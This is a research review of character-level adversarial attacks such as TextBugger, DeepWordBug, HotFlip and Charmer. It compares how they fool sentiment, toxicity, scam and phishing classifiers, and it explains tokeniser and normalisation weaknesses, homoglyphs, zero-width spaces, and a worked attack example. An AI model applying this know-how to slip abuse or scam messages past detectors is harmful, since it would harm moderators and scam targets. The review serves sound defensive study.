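# Do character-level attacks built on sentiment analysis work against toxicity, rumour, smishing and phishing detectors?

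## How text classifiers read characters, and what the four detectors do

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or acceptable for a comment, or scam or legitimate for a text message. A character-level attack deliberately changes individual characters in a text so that a classifier mislabels it while people can still read the original meaning. Researchers developed many of these attacks on film and product reviews, where misspelling "terrible" can help get a negative review labelled positive. Scams differ from reviews in length, wording and the features that give them away, so an attack that works on reviews may not work on scams and needs to be tested on them.

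### Five labelling tasks

Sentiment analysis sorts texts by the opinion they express. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers on two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative. IMDB has 50,000 reviews that average about 216 words, while the Rotten Tomatoes set has single sentences and snippets that average 32. Shops and streaming services use such labels in their rankings, so a seller gains if the software counts bad reviews as good, and a competitor gains from the opposite error.

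Toxicity detectors look for insults, harassment and other abuse in online discussion. The category is loosely defined, and Li and colleagues include even irony and sarcasm. A comment can be three words or several paragraphs long. The attacker is the person who posted the comment and wants it labelled non-toxic so that it stays up.

A rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has established whether it is true. Some datasets label whether a post is a rumour, and others label whether the claim turned out to be credible. The text is usually a social-media post of a sentence or two, sometimes with replies from other users. People who profit from the claim, politically or financially, want it to keep circulating. A survey by Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, treats rumours, hate speech, spam and sentiment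 as separate applications, although the same kinds of character edit appear in all of them.

Smishing is phishing by text message. The sender poses as someone the recipient might trust, such as a bank or a delivery firm, and tries to make them tap a link, call a number or hand over personal details. A single SMS holds 160 characters of the standard alphabet, or somewhere under thirty words. Smishing is often not labelled separately from other spam. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) count every unsolicited message as spam, including advertising, and treat smishing as part of that class. A result for "spam" therefore averages over harmless nuisances and fraud.

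Phishing emails attempt the same fraud at greater length, from two lines to several screens. Besides the body text, a detector can use the subject line, sender address and formatting to label an email as phishing or legitimate. In both kinds of scam, the sender wants the detector to choose the wrong label. Unlike a film reviewer, the sender must also keep part of the message, the payload, working for the scam to succeed, so a link has to open or a phone number has to connect. Salman and colleagues therefore did not let their visible attacks change web addresses, email addresses or phone numbers.

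A text classifier is also seldom the only barrier. For SMS, Salman and colleagues describe phone operators' firewalls that inspect routing data and sender identity, content analysis at the gateway, and phone apps that may combine a text classifier with blacklists of numbers and links. Altering the letters in a message affects only the text analysis. To isolate that analysis, the researchers sent their messages from a newly registered SIM card with no history.

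### From letters to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so software has to convert the text first. An optional cleaning step, called normalisation, may lowercase the text or replace unusual characters. The program then usually splits the text at spaces and punctuation. The tokeniser, which cuts text into the units a model receives, matches each piece against a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with a whole number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The classifier calculates a confidence value for each label from the sequence of vectors.

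No step in this chain records what a letter looks like. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) identifies this as a weakness of the language systems of its day, which had no built-in notion of visual similarity between characters. Human readers were only mildly affected, or not at all, when look-alikes replaced the usual letters. The damage an edit does depends first on the size of the units the tokeniser cuts the text into.

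The oldest design gives each whole word in its vocabulary a number, which the classifier maps to a vector. In a sentiment classifier, the vector for "terrible" is strongly associated with the "negative" label. If an attacker deletes an r, the result, "terible", is not in the vocabulary. The tokeniser gives it the same number as every other unknown word, so the classifier can no longer use it as evidence of negative sentiment. Li and colleagues point out that a dictionary can never cover every possible misspelling, since eight letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, of which only a tiny fraction are words.

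Most current models use word pieces instead. Hugging Face's *Components*, the documentation of a widely used tokeniser library, describes the common methods. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, cuts it off and repeats the process on the remainder. Unigram compares several possible splits and keeps the most probable. All three give common words their own entries and build rare words from fragments. "Terrible" is common enough to stay whole, but the misspelling "terible" might be split into "te", "ri" and "ble", none of which is closely associated with negative film reviews. A common enough typo can also get its own entry; Altıntaş and colleagues give "teh" as an example.

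A homoglyph is a character from another script or symbol set that looks like the one it replaces but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "e". Invisible characters take up no space on screen but are present in the text that the classifier receives. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automated fact-checking, both fall outside a model's dictionary, so the tokeniser turns a word containing them into the unknown token or into the wrong fragments. That is a fair summary for homoglyphs, but it applies to invisible characters only if the cleaning step leaves them in.

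Changing a character disrupts the input less when a model reads smaller units. A character-level model receives "terrible" as eight symbols, and a missing letter leaves seven of them in the right order. Byte-level models read the bytes that computers use to store text. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, its Cyrillic look-alike takes two, and a zero-width space, a common invisible character, takes three. The table shows how each design reads the word, assuming the text is not cleaned first.

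| Unit | "terrible" | One r missing | Cyrillic look-alike for one "e" | Zero-width space inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 1 known word | 1 unknown word | 1 unknown word | 1 unknown word |
| Word pieces | 1 piece | several fragments | several fragments, or unknown | several fragments, or unknown |
| Characters | 8 symbols | 7 symbols | 8 symbols, 1 of them foreign | 9 symbols |
| Bytes | 8 bytes | 7 bytes | 9 bytes | 11 bytes |

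Some models, such as GPT-2, start from bytes and merge frequent sequences into larger pieces. They never need an unknown token, but a character edit still breaks up words much as it does in other word-piece models.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens each edit changes across five families of tokeniser. With a tenth of the text corrupted, substituting one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained a character-level model and three word-piece models with the same recipe, then replaced one character in ten at random. The character-level model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while the word-piece models kept 49 to 55%. When character-level and word-level edits disturbed the same number of tokens, however, the word-level edits moved the model's internal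 representation about three times as far. The fragments of a misspelt word apparently still carry some of its meaning. These results are for random noise, and an attacker who chooses which characters to change can expect to do more harm per edit.

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokeniser's effect in another way, by training fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenisers. On English spelling errors, the byte-level model lost 4% of its accuracy and the average model lost 11%. That advantage nearly disappeared on a broader category that mixed typos with homoglyphs, scanning errors and spacing faults, where the byte-level model lost 14% and the average model 15%. Increasing model size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the average loss across all categories only from 26% to 22%.

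### Why some models never receive the invisible character

Whether a zero-width space has any effect depends on the text-cleaning code, which differs from model to model. The BERT cleaning routine in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, the published source code of the Hugging Face library, deletes every character in Unicode's control, format, unassigned and private-use classes. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character its code, classes the zero-width space as a format character. Unless a developer switches off this default routine, "terrible" with a zero-width space in the middle reaches a BERT model as plain "terrible", so the attack fails.

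A second cleaning rule, called Nmt, converts the zero-width space and its neighbours in the code chart into ordinary spaces, as the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1* shows. A zero-width space inside "terrible" therefore splits the word into "ter" and "rible", just as an ordinary space would, but readers can't see the edit. Many multilingual models take their vocabulary from a tokeniser program called SentencePiece. Its manual, *Use custom normalization rule*, gives a combination called nmt_nfkc as the default and also offers "identity", which means no cleaning. The chosen rule is stored in the model file, so two models built with the same program can treat the same message differently. Byte-level tokenisers can represent any character, and they pass on the zero-width space unless somebody adds a cleaning step.

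Cleaning does less against homoglyphs. Unicode (2025) defines normalisation forms that give equivalent strings the same binary representation, and Hugging Face's *Normalizers* shows one of these forms, NFKC, turning the joined character "ﬁ" into a separate "f" and "i". BERT's routine also strips accents when it lowercases, turning "é" into "e". But Unicode does not treat a Cyrillic letter as a variant of the Latin letter it resembles, so none of these steps converts it.

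The figures from Altıntaş and colleagues fit this. XGLM, whose tokeniser applies NFKC, lost 11% of its accuracy on text in decorative Unicode styles, compared with an average of 53% across the fourteen models. The benefit was much smaller on the English category that includes homoglyphs, where XGLM lost 12% and the average was 15%. However, that category also includes typos and spacing faults, so the result does not isolate the effect of homoglyphs.

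### Edits, access and placement

This field uses three families of edit: homoglyphs, invisible characters and visible edits. A visible edit inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter, or adds a space, in a way that a reader can notice. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations (2023)* makes the same distinction, stating that readers can tell when text has been altered by most character-level attacks, but not by those that use invisible or near-identical characters. A digit in place of a similar-looking letter counts as visible, as it does for Salman and colleagues, because a reader who looks closely will spot it.

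Experiments also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate directly which words influence its decision. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and has to submit altered versions of a text and compare the results. Li and colleagues attacked online services that return a confidence score, so they could see whether each attempt had moved the score in the right direction. An attacker would learn much less from a messaging app that only flags a text as spam.

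Access to the classifier helps an attacker decide where to place an edit. A targeted edit changes a word chosen because it matters to the classifier's decision, while a random edit can fall anywhere. A simple black-box way to find the important words is to delete each word in turn and note how far the classifier's confidence falls. Alsmadi and colleagues use "targeted" in another common sense, for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label. With only two labels, every attack is targeted in that sense because there is only one wrong label.

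In the white-box tests by Li and colleagues, changing a random 10% of the words in film reviews succeeded 0.8 to 2.7% of the time. Their own attack chose words by importance and succeeded 80 to 95% of the time, in most cases while changing fewer words. The gap is partly due to the changes themselves, because the attack tried five sorts of change on each word, including a substitute word, and kept whichever worked best. But placement also matters, because a random misspelling in a 216-word review will usually land on a word that hardly affects the label.

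The standard defence is adversarial training: training a classifier on attacked examples with their correct labels so that it learns to withstand the attack.

### Two measures of damage

Papers on sentiment analysis mostly report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. For a detector, a more practical measure is recall under attack, the share of harmful texts it still catches after someone edits them.

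Suppose that a filter receives 100 scam messages and catches 90. An attacker edits those 90, and 45 of them now get through. The attack success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Recall has fallen from 90% to 45%, because the ten messages that the filter missed from the start still count as missed. Now take a weaker filter that catches only 60 of the 100, and let the same attack free 15 of them. The attack success rate is 25%, which looks twice as good, yet recall under attack is again 45%. As long as the messages missed at the start stay missed, the two measures are connected by a simple formula:

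recall under attack = recall before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

A low success rate can therefore make a poor detector look good, so comparing studies also requires each detector's recall before the attack. A success rate from film reviews may also combine errors in both directions, negative to positive and positive to negative, whereas a scammer benefits only when a scam message is classified as legitimate. A filter that blocks every message has 100% recall under any attack, so comparisons also need the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly blocks.

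## The starting point: attacks on film and product reviews

Most character-level attacks on reviews follow the same procedure. A program scores each word by how much it contributes to the classifier's decision, edits the highest-scoring word and submits the new text. It then moves on to the next word, stopping when the label flips, which counts as a success, or when the text has changed too much to pass for the original. Published attacks differ in how they score words, which edits they permit and how many candidates they test. These differences explain much of the variation in their success rates, which range from 3% to 100%.

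### How TextBugger picks a word and an edit

TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, has a white-box and a black-box version. With white-box access, the importance of word i is a partial derivative:

C(i) = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the review, xᵢ is the classifier's representation of its i-th word, and F(x) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The derivative measures how quickly that confidence changes when xᵢ shifts slightly and the other words stay the same.

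The black-box version uses the drop in confidence when the word is deleted:

C(i) = F(whole text) − F(text without word i)

That takes one query per word, so a long review requires many queries. The program therefore first submits each sentence to the classifier on its own. It sets aside any sentence whose label differs from the whole review's, then starts with the sentence the classifier labels with the highest confidence. The reasoning is that most sentences in a review describe facts, while a few express the opinion.

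TextBugger then tries up to five edits on the chosen word:

- inserting a space, but only in words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones
- deleting a letter other than the first or last
- swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word of more than four letters
- replacing a character with a look-alike or with its neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning.

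TextBugger keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most. Its fifth type of edit is not a character edit, so TextBugger's success rates don't measure character edits alone.

After every edit, a separate neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the original and edited text into vectors. The program calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If this similarity is 0.8 or below, the program abandons the review and counts the attack as a failure.

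### One review, worked by hand

Take the one-sentence review "The acting was dreadful and the plot was dull", and suppose that a classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.94. All the confidences in this example are invented. The black-box version of TextBugger deletes each of the nine words in turn:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.68 | 0.26 |
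| dull | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| plot | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| acting | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| any other word | 0.93 or 0.94 | 0.01 or less |

The program starts with "dreadful", which is too long for an inserted space, so four candidates remain. Deleting a letter ("dreadfl") gives a confidence of 0.69, swapping two letters ("draedful") gives 0.70, and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("dreadfyl") gives 0.67. Replacing the word with "awful" raises the confidence to 0.95, since "awful" is just as negative. The program keeps "dreadfyl" because it gives the lowest confidence. The similarity to the original is 0.95, well above the threshold, but the label is still negative.

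So the program moves on to "dull", which is too short for a swap. The best remaining edit is a space in the middle, "du ll", which lowers the confidence in the negative label to 0.42. The classifier now labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.58. The similarity is 0.90, so the attack counts as a success. It took 18 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and four for each of the two edited words.

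The two edits together lowered the confidence by 0.52, although their importance scores add up to only 0.44. After the edit to "dreadful", the decision depended more on "dull". TextBugger misses such shifts because it ranks the words once, before it edits any of them.

### HotFlip and DeepWordBug

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses white-box access to choose the exact letter. It targets classifiers that read individual characters and represent each one as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that letter. Changing an "a" to a "b" moves the 1 from one position to another. If J is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong, the estimated effect of the change is:

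(∂J/∂x at the position for "b") − (∂J/∂x at the position for "a")

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible letter change in the text. Testing the changes one by one would take a query for each possible letter at each position. To find several edits that work well together, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step and extends those.

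HotFlip's well-known results come from news articles, which the classifier had to sort by topic. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, the classifier mislabelled more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. On film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only a version that replaces whole words under strict rules about meaning. It succeeded on 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The review attacks build on HotFlip, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not measure how well character edits work on reviews.

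DeepWordBug has results for reviews. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) proposed four ways to score a word without access to the classifier's internals. The Replace-1 score swaps the word for the "unknown" token and measures the drop in confidence. The temporal head score compares the confidence on the text up to and including the word with the confidence on the text before it. The temporal tail score compares the confidence on the text from the word onwards with the confidence on the text after it. The combined score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores.

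DeepWordBug then changes a letter at random in each of the top-ranked words. Whether it inserts, deletes or replaces a letter hardly matters against a word-level model, which treats all unknown words alike. The program works down the ranking until it reaches its edit limit, without checking whether the label has flipped. In the main experiment the limit was 30 edits, one per word. The Amazon reviews tested averaged 83 words and the Yelp reviews 130, so the attack misspelt roughly a third of a typical Amazon review and a quarter of a typical Yelp one.

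On reviews with two labels, attacks using the best of the four scores cut the accuracy of a word-level LSTM (a network that reads text in order and retains information from earlier words) from 95.5% to 36.2% on Amazon and from 95.9% to 34.5% on Yelp. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Thirty misspellings in random words left accuracy at 93.9% on Amazon and 95.4% on Yelp. A character-level network also fell, from about 95% to 46.4% on Amazon and 42.8% on Yelp, so reading letters instead of words gave little protection.

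### Typos against BERT

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) allowed only one or two misspellings per review, because a review with many would look odd. They left alone common function words, words of fewer than four letters, and the first and last letters of every other word, since psychologists had found that people can read words with jumbled interiors. The program could swap letters, drop or add one, or replace one with its keyboard neighbour. It tried every permitted edit until one flipped the label, without using an importance score. For a second edit, it kept the change that had lowered the confidence most and searched again.

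The texts were single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard collection of film reviews. One edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%. Human readers still recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled the classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

Models that split text into units smaller than words handle random typos better, but they were more vulnerable to this attack. A single edit made the word-level model lose 26% of its correct labels, compared with 49% for BERT and 54% for the character-level model. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can create for each model. A word-level model treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same input, so an attacker gains little by trying more than one. Each misspelling gives a word-piece or character-level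 model a different input, so a program can test hundreds of them until one works.

Their defence puts a second model in front of the classifier to predict the intended words. For each word, this word recogniser takes as input the first letter, the last letter and the unordered set of letters in between, together with the surrounding words. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change that input, so BERT's accuracy under swaps was 88.3%, the same as with no attack. Against all four kinds of edit, the defence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary spelling corrector and 47.0% for adversarial training.

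The recogniser that protected BERT best replaced any word it failed to identify with a neutral word such as "a". It got 10.6% of words wrong, while the most accurate version, which passed unidentified words to a larger backup model, got 6.9% wrong. The neutral version still protected BERT slightly better, 75.0% to 73.0%, because it gave the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

### Charmer

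Charmer, introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is the strongest of these attacks on reviews. It combines the exhaustive approach with a shortlist. It first tests every position in the text, one at a time, by replacing a character with a space or inserting a space between characters, and records how much each change hurts the classifier. At the 20 most sensitive positions, it then tries deletion and every character in the dataset's alphabet. It keeps the edit that hurts the classifier most and, if the label hasn't flipped, ranks all the positions again. Repeating the ranking accounts for changes in importance after an edit, like the one that made "dull" more important in the worked example.

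Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and its predecessors on the same BERT model and SST sentences, with a limit of ten edits for Charmer. They also tested Llama 2-Chat, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, by asking it to classify the sentences. To save computing time, they used a faster version of Charmer on Llama 2-Chat and left out the attack by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Attack | Success against BERT | Average character edits | Success against Llama 2-Chat |
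|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68% | 6.0 | 42% |
| DeepWordBug | 81% | 3.7 | 51% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 91% | 2.2 | not tested |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 95% (fast version) |

The larger model resisted the older attacks noticeably better, but it lost most of that advantage when the attacker searched harder. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current systems, so these percentages are not estimates for a large model from 2026.

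The order of the first two rows is surprising, because Li and colleagues had found TextBugger stronger than DeepWordBug on all ten sentiment services they tested. But they had limited DeepWordBug to changing 10% of the words, or about three in a short review. TextBugger's similarity threshold may also have weakened it against BERT. The Universal Sentence Encoder seems to lower similarity scores sharply for misspellings. DeepWordBug's texts scored 0.80 on average after fewer than four character edits, while those of TextFooler, which replaces whole words, scored 0.82 after changes equivalent to 17 characters. If a few typos are enough to push a text below the threshold, TextBugger has to abandon its attack on reviews that a person could still read easily.

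Tests with Charmer also showed how much the word-recognition defence depended on restricting the attacker. Against this defence, Charmer succeeded 70% of the time under all the restrictions on first letters, last letters and so on, 99% when it could also edit first letters, and 100% with no restrictions. A stricter defence from 2020, which maps groups of similar-looking words to one shared code, held Charmer to 1% under the restrictions, but allowing characters other than lowercase English letters was enough to raise this to 98%.

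Adversarial training worked better than it had in 2019. Training BERT on one-edit Charmer attacks cut their success rate from 64% to 20%, but also lowered accuracy on clean text from 92.4% to 87.2%. Pruthi and colleagues had seen almost no benefit because their model didn't handle edits to words it had not been trained on. The Charmer training kept generating new worst-case edits as the model learned, which may be why the effect carried over to new sentences. Such attacks are now also used as training tools, and the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists TextBugger as one.

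### A much smaller effect on Arabic book reviews

Character edits did far less damage in Laatyaoui and Saber's *Adversarial examples in Arabic language* (2026). They used DeepWordBug's combined score to find the most important words in Arabic book reviews, then made one small change to each, modelled on common writing mistakes. Their program either replaced a letter with one that sounds similar or added an alif, a letter that is silent in some positions, to the end of the word. Separate tests edited one, two and five words.

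The model's accuracy fell from 74.08% to 71.84%, 70.86% and 69.23%. The headline figure of 3.44% is the average of those three losses in percentage points, not an attack success rate. The losses correspond to success rates of about 3% for one edit and 6.5% for five.

The attack made one predetermined change to the top word in each review, whereas Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit. The model also matters. Laatyaoui and Saber used bert-base-uncased, the English version of BERT, which has very few Arabic word pieces in its vocabulary. It probably splits Arabic text almost into single letters, so changing one letter leaves most of the input intact. This fine-grained input would help an attacker who could try hundreds of edits, but this attack tried only one per review. The training reviews presumably also contain many misspellings like those the attack introduced, which would make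 the model less sensitive to them.

Editing the most important word still lowered scores more than editing a random one, by 2.24 points compared with 1.20. An earlier method for Arabic, which replaces letters with ones that look alike, lowered scores by 4.28 points, but native readers noticed its edits slightly more often, in 52% of reviews compared with 44%.

### Why the reported effects differ so widely

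With a single edit per review, BERT lost 3% of its correct labels on Arabic book reviews and 49% on English film reviews. The LSTM lost 62% on Amazon reviews after thirty edits, and BERT lost all of its correct labels after up to ten Charmer edits. The number of edits doesn't explain these differences by itself, since changing one well-chosen letter did nearly as much damage as thirty hastily chosen edits.

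How thoroughly each attack searches for edits explains more. DeepWordBug and the Arabic attack choose their edits without testing them. TextBugger compares a few candidates per word, Pruthi and colleagues try all the permitted ones, and Charmer searches a wider range of edits and updates its ranking as it goes. On the same BERT model and sentences, more thorough searches succeed more often, except that TextBugger scores low. An exhaustive search measures the worst case but needs a great many queries, and Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may get only a few.

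The rules also differ. An attack that may alter first letters, insert spaces or substitute whole words has more ways to succeed, while a strict similarity threshold rules some of them out. Comparisons across papers also mix these effects with differences in language, model and text length. A success rate measured on reviews therefore depends on the attack, its rules and the particular classifier, and only experiments that hold two of these fixed can isolate the effect of the third.

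### What the review setting takes for granted

Review experiments usually count an attack as successful whether it makes a positive review look negative or the reverse, but one may be easier than the other. The accuracy and recall figures in the Arabic study imply that one edit lowered the model's accuracy by about 3.5 points on negative reviews but only 1.0 on positive ones. An average over both directions would overstate an attacker's chances in one and understate them in the other.

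The experiments also assume that the attacker controls the whole text. The attacker can edit any word that meets the rules on length and position, and the classifier receives no other input. This assumption fits a seller who writes fake reviews, but it is less realistic when a detector also reads material the attacker doesn't control, such as other people's replies to a rumour.

Finally, a film review has no payload, such as a link that must keep working, so the program can alter whichever word matters most to the classifier. A fake review also serves part of its purpose once software counts it as positive, even if nobody reads it. A scam message that gets past the filter still has to persuade its recipient, and a misspelling that would be harmless in a review could make the recipient suspicious.

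## The same attacks run on several tasks

Some research teams have run the same attack on more than one task, which removes differences between attacks from the comparison. Two of these studies cover both reviews and abusive comments. In each study, the attacks also worked on abuse detectors, and success rates varied more between datasets and products than between the two tasks.

### TextBugger on reviews and toxic comments

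After attacking film reviews, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had labelled for a Kaggle competition. They merged six kinds of abuse into a single "toxic" class, dropped comments over 200 words and kept 12,630 toxic and 12,630 non-toxic ones. The comments average 55 words, longer than the Rotten Tomatoes reviews but much shorter than the IMDB ones.

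For each dataset they trained the same three kinds of model: logistic regression (a simple linear model), a convolutional network or CNN (which detects short patterns of neighbouring words) and an LSTM. They attacked these models with the white-box version of TextBugger, and used the black-box version against commercial services and fastText, a classifier published by Facebook. The table gives the attack success rate, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

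| Target | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% (4.9%) | 92.7% (6.1%) | 92.3% (10.3%) |
| CNN | 90.5% (4.2%) | 85.1% (9.8%) | 82.5% (10.8%) |
| LSTM | 86.7% (6.9%) | 80.2% (10.2%) | 94.8% (9.5%) |
| Google | 70.1% (1.9%) | 86.9% (3.8%) | 60.1% (5.6%) |
| IBM | 97.1% (8.6%) | 98.8% (4.6%) | 61.8% (7.0%) |
| fastText | 85.4% (5.0%) | 65.5% (3.9%) | 58.2% (5.7%) |
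| ParallelDots | 92.0% (2.2%) | 91.7% (4.2%) | 82.1% (4.0%) |
| Aylien | 90.0% (1.4%) | 94.1% (3.5%) | 68.4% (32.0%) |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% (5.7%) | 96.8% (4.2%) | not tested |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% (1.2%) | 95.7% (4.8%) | not tested |
| TheySay | 94.3% (4.1%) | 90.2% (3.1%) | not tested |
| TextProcessing | 97.2% (8.9%) | 87.0% (5.7%) | not tested |
| Mashape | 65.7% (6.1%) | 94.8% (5.1%) | not tested |

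The first three rows are the fairest comparison because the attack, similarity threshold, model designs and class balance were the same on every dataset. Only the texts and their length differed. Toxic comments were slightly harder to attack than reviews for logistic regression and the CNN but easier for the LSTM, so these rows show no consistent effect of the task. Small gaps also mean little here, because the paper gives the LSTM result on Rotten Tomatoes as 80.2% in one place and 88.2% in another.

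The share of words changed is harder to interpret because it depends on text length. TextBugger changed about 10% of the words in a toxic comment and 4 to 7% in an IMDB review, but at the average lengths that is five or six words in a comment, compared with nine to fifteen in a review.

TextBugger succeeded less often on toxic comments than on reviews against all five service providers with results for both tasks. Its average success rate was 66% on comments and 87% on both IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. DeepWordBug, which makes only character edits, also succeeded less often on comments (41%) than on IMDB (58%) or Rotten Tomatoes (63%).

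However, the products differ between the two tasks. Google's toxicity detector, Perspective, is separate from its sentiment service. Li and colleagues trained the IBM and fastText toxicity classifiers themselves, whereas the fastText sentiment model was already trained on Amazon reviews. Since the gap doesn't appear consistently when the model design is the same, the products are at least as likely to explain it as the task.

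Even the lower success rates would be a serious problem for a moderator. Perspective labelled 98.7% of the comments correctly before the attack. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, it must have caught at least 97% of the toxic ones. If the 60.1% success rate applies to those, it caught only about 39% of the toxic comments under attack.

### Defences and readers in the TextBugger study

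Running the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling corrector removed most of the gap between tasks. Averaged over Google, IBM and fastText, the three providers with results on every dataset, TextBugger's success rate fell from 84% to 23% on IMDB, from 84% to 34% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 60% to 26% on toxic comments.

Adversarial training also helped about equally on both datasets. Li and colleagues retrained their own models with 2,000 altered texts added to each dataset. The three models then misclassified 28.0%, 15.7% and 11.6% of altered IMDB reviews, and 27.6%, 15.4% and 11.0% of altered comments. However, the test appears to have reused existing altered texts. An attacker who searched for new edits against the retrained models would probably do better.

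An attacker who can't query a service many times can prepare texts that fool their own model, then try them on the service. With the same three providers, this worked about 22% of the time on reviews and 28% on toxic comments. The researchers had trained the IBM and fastText toxicity classifiers on the same collection of comments as their own models, which may explain the difference.

To check that people could still understand the altered texts, Li and colleagues showed 500 originals and 500 successful attacks to 297 paid online workers. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed only 30% of the changes, and inserted spaces were the easiest to spot. The study pools IMDB reviews with toxic comments, so it can't show whether people label altered toxic comments as accurately as altered film reviews.

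### TCAB: twelve attacks on six datasets

In *TCAB* (the Text Classification Attack Benchmark), Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack programs against BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained each model on three sentiment datasets and three abuse datasets. They collected 1.5 million successful attacks to help develop software that recognises which attack produced a text. The success rates also allow a comparison between sentiment and abuse detection with the same models.

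The sentiment data consist of tweets about climate change, IMDB reviews and SST-2, a set of short phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The abuse data consist of Wikipedia comments, tweets from the Hatebase collection and news-site comments from the Civil Comments platform.

| Attack | Climate tweets | IMDB | SST-2 | Wikipedia | Hatebase | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average words per text* | 17 | 231 | 19 | 68 | 14 | 51 |
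| **Character edits** | | | | | | |
| DeepWordBug | 86% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 76% | 99% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 43% | 19% | 59% | 35% | 40% | 67% |
| VIPER | 62% | 88% | 63% | 66% | 67% | 75% |
| **Mixed or unclear** | | | | | | |
| TextBugger (TextAttack) | 74% | 57% | 68% | 65% | 56% | 95% |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack) | 81% | 79% | 65% | 74% | 54% | 97% |
| HotFlip | 52% | 36% | 42% | 37% | 35% | 75% |
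| **Word replacement** | | | | | | |
| BAE | 52% | 36% | 68% | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| TextFooler | 92% | 51% | 94% | 82% | 83% | 98% |
| PSO | 59% | 27% | 72% | 31% | 35% | 62% |
| Genetic | 67% | 46% | 34% | 45% | 13% | 80% |
| FasterGenetic | 38% | 11% | 30% | 32% | 33% | 66% |
| IGA | 52% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 54% | 64% |

VIPER replaces random characters with similar-looking ones. The software packages TextAttack and OpenAttack each contain a version of TextBugger. Asthana and colleagues class the attack by Pruthi and colleagues as word-level, but it misspells words, so it belongs with the character edits. They class HotFlip as character-level, but its limits on word meaning and part of speech suggest that they used the whole-word version.

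The three attacks that edit only characters succeeded 64% of the time on average on the sentiment datasets and 67% on the abuse datasets. The six word-replacement attacks averaged 49% on sentiment and 54% on abuse. Both types of attack did slightly better on abuse because of Civil Comments. Character attacks averaged 80% there, but only 60% on Wikipedia and 61% on Hatebase, close to the 60 to 67% on the sentiment datasets. Success rates therefore differed more among the abuse datasets than between abuse and sentiment.

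Across all datasets and attack methods, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against RoBERTa, 63% against BERT and 61% against XLNet. Success therefore depended much less on the victim model than on the attack method.

### What changed along with the task

Text length had a strong effect on some attacks, partly because Asthana and colleagues allowed at most 500 queries per text. Deleting each word of an average IMDB review in turn takes about 230 queries before the first edit. The exhaustive search by Pruthi and colleagues can reach the limit long before it finishes a review of that length, which probably explains why it succeeded on 59% of SST-2 phrases but only 19% of IMDB reviews. DeepWordBug searches much less, and its success rate was only five points lower on IMDB than on SST-2.

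The models also process only the first 128 tokens of an IMDB review, about half the average length, so an edit after that point can't change the predicted label.

The programs attacked sentiment texts in both directions, from positive to negative and from negative to positive, but on abuse data they attacked only toxic comments that the detector had caught.

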